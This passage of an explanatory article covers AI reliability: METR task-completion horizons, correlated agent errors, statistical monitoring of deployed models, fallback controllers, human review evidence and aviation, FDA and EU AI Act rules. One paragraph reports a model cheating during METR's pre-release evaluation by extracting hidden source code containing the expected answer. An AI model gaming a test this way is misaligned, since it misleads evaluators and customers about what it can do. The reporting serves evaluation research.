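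Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the agent misunderstands 1% of tasks from the start and gets every step of them wrong, but makes no errors on the rest. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of the tasks. Correlation between steps can therefore make an agent much more likely to complete a long task than the simple calculation suggests.

Correlated errors make agents less effective at catching each other's mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of errors will both miss only one in 10,000, but two that miss the same errors will both miss one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

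### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on tasks that are mostly in software, then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human completion time. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon therefore reflects how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the agent works.

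The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post that quotes METR's results.

A model with a 50% success rate can reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. Among METR's tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at each task and a perfect checker would solve 97% of the tasks. With the pattern METR found, they would solve at most about two-thirds.

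Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

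This growth is the best argument that scale will eventually make models reliable. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, but it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, or 1/280 of its 50% horizon. If the chance of failure were instead constant for each minute of human work, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025, the 99% horizon would be about two minutes, or 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, these estimates would put the 99% horizon roughly two to two and a half years behind the 50% horizon.

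That estimate is fragile. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A slight change in success rate can also greatly change a horizon within that 2-to-30-minute range, such as GPT-5's 80% horizon.

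The horizon lengths are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the rapid growth is better established than the length of any single horizon.

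Stronger models can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Real tasks rarely come with a hidden answer, so a success rate that counts those runs as successes would overstate what the model can do for customers.

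### Work without an answer key

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Developers train models on similar tasks because automatic scores make good training signals. Moving from those tasks to work that requires judgment is another kind of shift. METR's November update included some of this work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of Rabanser's co-authors, said these shortfalls on open-ended tasks were unsurprising.

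The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is only one organization's standard, but a buyer who relied on the index could have chosen a model that didn't meet it.

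## How do operators and regulators manage without a guarantee?

A buyer cannot tell from a benchmark index or an error bound how a model will perform after conditions change. Operators therefore monitor models in use and design the surrounding systems so that errors do less harm, and regulators have begun to require both.

### Watching the inputs

The easiest monitor to run compares recent inputs with the test data and raises an alarm when they differ. It needs no labels, so it can run on every case from the first day. But inputs can change without the model making more errors. If the bank's mix of salaried and self-employed applicants moved from 50:50 to 90:10, the monitor would raise an alarm even though the model's error rate had fallen from 12.5% to 6.5%. With enough data, the monitor also reacts to trivial changes. If the share of messages containing links rose from 26% to 26.2% between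 two samples of a million messages each, the difference would be more than three standard errors.

This kind of monitor also misses concept shift, like the office staff changing their minds about newsletters. Methods that estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases miss it too.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether errors have risen by more than a stated tolerance, whatever the type of shift. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags across them did not consistently push the error rate past the tolerance, but moving them to one side did, even though that is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a human reader.

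### Betting against the model

Measuring errors takes labelled cases, and checking for changes repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single look at the data. If nothing has changed, an operator who runs a fresh test each week has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 weeks.

Sequential tests stay valid however often the operator looks. Many of them work like a bet. Suppose the office filter's error rate was 5%, and someone starts with $1 and bets that it has risen to 7%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 7/5, and each right answer multiplies it by 93/95. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

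0.05 × 7/5 + 0.95 × 93/95 = 1

so the game is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, a player who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

If the true error rate is 7%, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.0038 per case on average. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 800 labelled cases. If the staff label one message in a hundred, the filter handles about 80,000 messages before then. The table shows the same calculation for other increases in the error rate, with each bet tuned to the increase that occurred.

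| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labelled cases before the alarm, on average | Decisions, if 1 in 100 is labelled | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 7% | 800 | 80,000 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 145 | 14,500 | 725 |

Small rises in loss do more total damage than large ones before anyone notices them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds, for a related method, that the expected detection delay grows as the rise in loss shrinks. Large changes are easy to catch. For example, the change of mind about newsletters raised the filter's error rate from 5% to 14%, which a suitable bet would reveal after about 50 labelled messages.

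These delays are close to the shortest possible. The calculation treats the old error rate as known, but if that rate came from 50 errors in 1,000 test cases, it could be as high as 6.3%. If the new rate is actually 7%, showing that it is above 6.3% takes more than 7,000 labelled cases.

The calculation also assumes that the bet began when the errors rose. While the filter works normally, the bettor slowly loses money, and after 1,000 normal cases the $1 has typically shrunk to about 3 cents. That roughly doubles the delay in noticing a rise. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new bet at every case and raising the alarm when any bet succeeds. With so many bets, a false alarm will eventually occur. An alarm level of $20 now guarantees only that the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 20 labelled cases. To raise that minimum to 10,000, the operator has to set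 the level at $10,000, and the delay in noticing a rise to 7% becomes about 2,400 labelled cases.

The main guarantee in Podkopaev and Ramdas's work assumes that cases are independent and the loss is bounded, but it assumes nothing about how the source changes. When the source keeps drifting, however, the guarantee applies to the average error since monitoring began. If a model's error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 cases and 7% afterwards, its average error passes 6% only after another 10,000 cases.

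The labelled cases must also be a random sample of the decisions. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its labels cover only the loans it approved.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that supplements a few true labels with labels from a second model. At each step, the monitor receives one case with a true label and fifteen without, and the second model labels all sixteen. The monitor uses the second model's labels to compute the average loss on the fifteen, then corrects it by the difference between the loss under the true label and the loss under the second model's label on the case that has both. The second model's errors cancel out on average, so the limit on false alarms holds however poor that model is.

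The gain in speed was modest. In a test on a small question-answering model, harder questions began at step 200, and the model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about 450 with the strongest labelling model, compared with 530 using true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who accepted only a lower chance would wait longer. Priye and colleagues found similarly slow detection in simulated customer requests.

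### When the labels are late

Some outcomes aren't known for weeks or years, and a company can't wait that long to find out whether its model is working. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service won't renew. The actual outcomes are known 37 days later.

Suppose the records suddenly show less listening. Users may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a database fault may have replaced some users' activity with zeros, without making them any more likely to leave. Reweighting old cases assumes the first explanation. In a demonstration by Leest and colleagues, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 1 point when behaviour had changed, but was off by 16 points when half of the records had lost their activity data.

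In one method, engineers use logs from the data pipeline to identify which faults have occurred. They reproduce those faults in old, labelled data, for example by deleting the same share of users' ages as is now missing. They then reweight the old users to resemble the current ones, using only variables that the faults did not affect, and test the model on the result. Undoing one simulated fault at a time shows how much each repair would help.

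On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, the estimated F1 score was off by an average of 4.8 points under the assumption that nothing had changed, 4.0 with reweighting alone, and 2.6 with the combined method. The estimates also helped to rank repairs. In one week of the music example, a failed join affected a substantial share of records, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed table of payment methods mattered much more.

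The method missed the sharpest fall in performance in the music example. It came in week 8, as the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish. They also simulated the faults and, in most experiments, assumed that engineers had identified all of them, which is less likely in a real pipeline. The method is a good way to decide which known fault to fix first, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

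### Limiting what an error can do

Because monitoring is slow, operators also need to limit errors that occur before an alarm. They can start by stating where the system may be used. Pan and colleagues recommend that this operating envelope specify the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system relies on. For a software agent, they suggest describing its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as tightly as an untrusted account's. Separate software should enforce these restrictions so that the agent cannot override them.

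A simpler backup can provide a guarantee in some physical systems. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design in which a complex controller runs only while a simple, verified one could still take over safely. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop from top speed. If a monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. If the monitor applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 metres, the robot will not drive into anything stationary, whatever the network does.

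The guarantee now depends on the brakes and the distance sensor. It holds under any change that confuses only the network, but it can fail if a wet floor halves the braking force, which doubles the stopping distance to 4 metres. If another learned model has to recognize the obstacle, the guarantee depends on a learned model again. The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and there is no simple verified substitute for a chatbot that gives legal advice.

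Staged release, in which a new version first serves a small share of users, helps most when labels arrive late. Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day, labels one in a hundred of them after 37 days, and installs a version that raises the error rate from 5% to 7%. If everyone gets the new version, it will have made about 740,000 extra errors by the time the increase is detected. If 1% of users get it, it will have made about 9,000. With instant labels, the total would be about 1,600 either way, because detection takes the same number of decisions. Staged release can't protect against changes in the world after the rollout is complete.

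Operators also have more time to correct errors when a model's actions can be reversed. A shop can refund a wrong charge even if the alarm comes late, but a patient who was wrongly sent home may already have come to harm by then.

### How well do people catch the errors?

Human review is the most common safeguard, and the evidence on it is mixed. People miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for people reviewing a model's output, they will become less alert as the model improves, which will cancel part of the benefit.

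People also defer to AI systems. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Reviewers who defer this much would miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch.

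A wider analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were more accurate than the system, and to hurt when the system was more accurate. Adding a reviewer to an accurate model can therefore make the final decisions worse, because the reviewer will overrule some right answers as well as wrong ones.

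Review can work well when operators design it around a measured result. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, which is what matters to patients. Other operators can measure their reviewers by planting known errors among the cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

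### What aviation regulators ask for

Engineers develop conventional aircraft software in a V-shaped process. They break the requirements into smaller parts, write the code, and verify each level on the way back up. In two projects between 2019 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this process to neural networks, using camera systems that guide landings and spot other aircraft as examples.

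*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting W-shaped process. Developers prepare data to match the requirements, train a model and evaluate it on a separate test set. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because converting it for that hardware could invalidate the earlier performance guarantee. A final independent check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the developers used the data correctly.

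Cima and colleagues consider monitoring in flight essential, because a guarantee for unseen data holds only if the inputs come from the distribution identified during development. An input monitor suits this task better than it suits spam filtering or credit scoring, because what counts as an aircraft in a photograph rarely changes, which makes concept shift a smaller danger.

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people, a concept paper, EASA asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalization bounds. Research that EASA commissioned suggests that this is feasible only for some networks. For that research, the MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) tried several bounds on aviation tasks. It reported in May 2024 that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive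 for deep ones. It also warned that some norm-based measures get worse as generalization improves. The consortium recommended supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, and asked how the remaining errors of a model with 95% accuracy are distributed.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote them partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, and intends them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rulemaking, bases the work on the 2024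 concept paper, which covers only models frozen at approval and so excludes learning during operation.

Freezing the model ensures that the version used in flight is the one that was tested. But operating conditions can still change, and any retrained version needs new evidence.

Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which it says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Under EASA's definitions, a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. No rules yet cover these systems, for which the need for a guarantee is greatest.

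### Medical devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes demanded strong test evidence for unattended use. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The developers tested it against preset performance targets on patients at ten primary-care sites, the setting where doctors would use it. The device caught 87% of those with more than mild disease, with a 95% interval of 82% to 91%. A held-out test of this kind supports an exact bound.

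Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. The developers of 126 of them had submitted only retrospective studies, and 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. This is a serious gap in the evidence, given how sepsis alarms and chest X-ray models have performed at new hospitals.

A manufacturer that wants to retrain a medical device's model for new conditions may normally have to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, American law has let the agency approve certain changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In final guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended that such a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye scanner could plan to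 add a new type of camera and specify the test data and the minimum share of cases the retrained model must detect. If the model missed that minimum, the maker could not release it under the plan.

This is a sensible way to handle foreseen changes, and it avoids the choice between an outdated model and an unchecked update. But it doesn't show when a model has become outdated. In September 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift.

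### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that assess job applicants or individuals' creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a confidence level, so a provider could declare 95% from a small test without disclosing that the true figure might be 85%.

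Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use. It doesn't specify how large a rise in errors they must be able to detect, or how soon. A lender that labelled a few hundred cases a year could have a monitoring plan and still take years to notice its error rate rise from 5% to 7%. The Act also requires human oversight, and mentions the risk that overseers will rely too much on the system's output. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 lets providers specify changes in advance, much as the FDA does.

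Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but they were not ready in time. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council approved changes to the Act in June. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

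### A substitute, or a lower standard?

Carchidi argues that industry has quietly stopped expecting models to be reliable enough to run without supervision. On this view, monitoring plans and human reviewers let companies ship products that would have failed that earlier standard.

Aviation rules have never required a proven failure rate for software, and their one-in-a-billion failure target excluded software faults. Certification instead depends on a disciplined development process, with stricter requirements where a fault would do more harm. Basing the safety case for a neural network on its development process therefore continues an existing practice, as does providing a backup system that works when the main one fails.

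But the older process relied on properties that neural networks lack. Engineers can trace each line of conventional code to a requirement and measure whether their tests have exercised every branch. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight, and a single test can exercise every neuron in a network. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* acknowledges part of the problem, describing the present certification specifications, with reference to those for small aeroplanes, as inadequate for machine learning. The new evidence about data, testing and monitoring has to make up for the loss of traceability and meaningful branch coverage, and it does not yet have a long safety record.

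EASA has responded mainly by keeping its first rules narrow. They exclude generative AI and Level 3 systems, and the guidance behind them assumes frozen models. This cautious approach is hard to call a lowered standard. That criticism fits better where providers can choose their own accuracy metric, monitoring plan and definition of an acceptable result, as the AI Act's wording largely allows until standards settle the details.

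Operators of general-purpose chatbots and agents seldom state an operating domain that would exclude anything, and no simple backup can take over the task. The person reviewing an answer is often the customer, who asked because they didn't know it. When a chatbot gave illegal advice, New York City responded by strengthening the warning to users, which shifted the checking to them even though they were the least able to do it.
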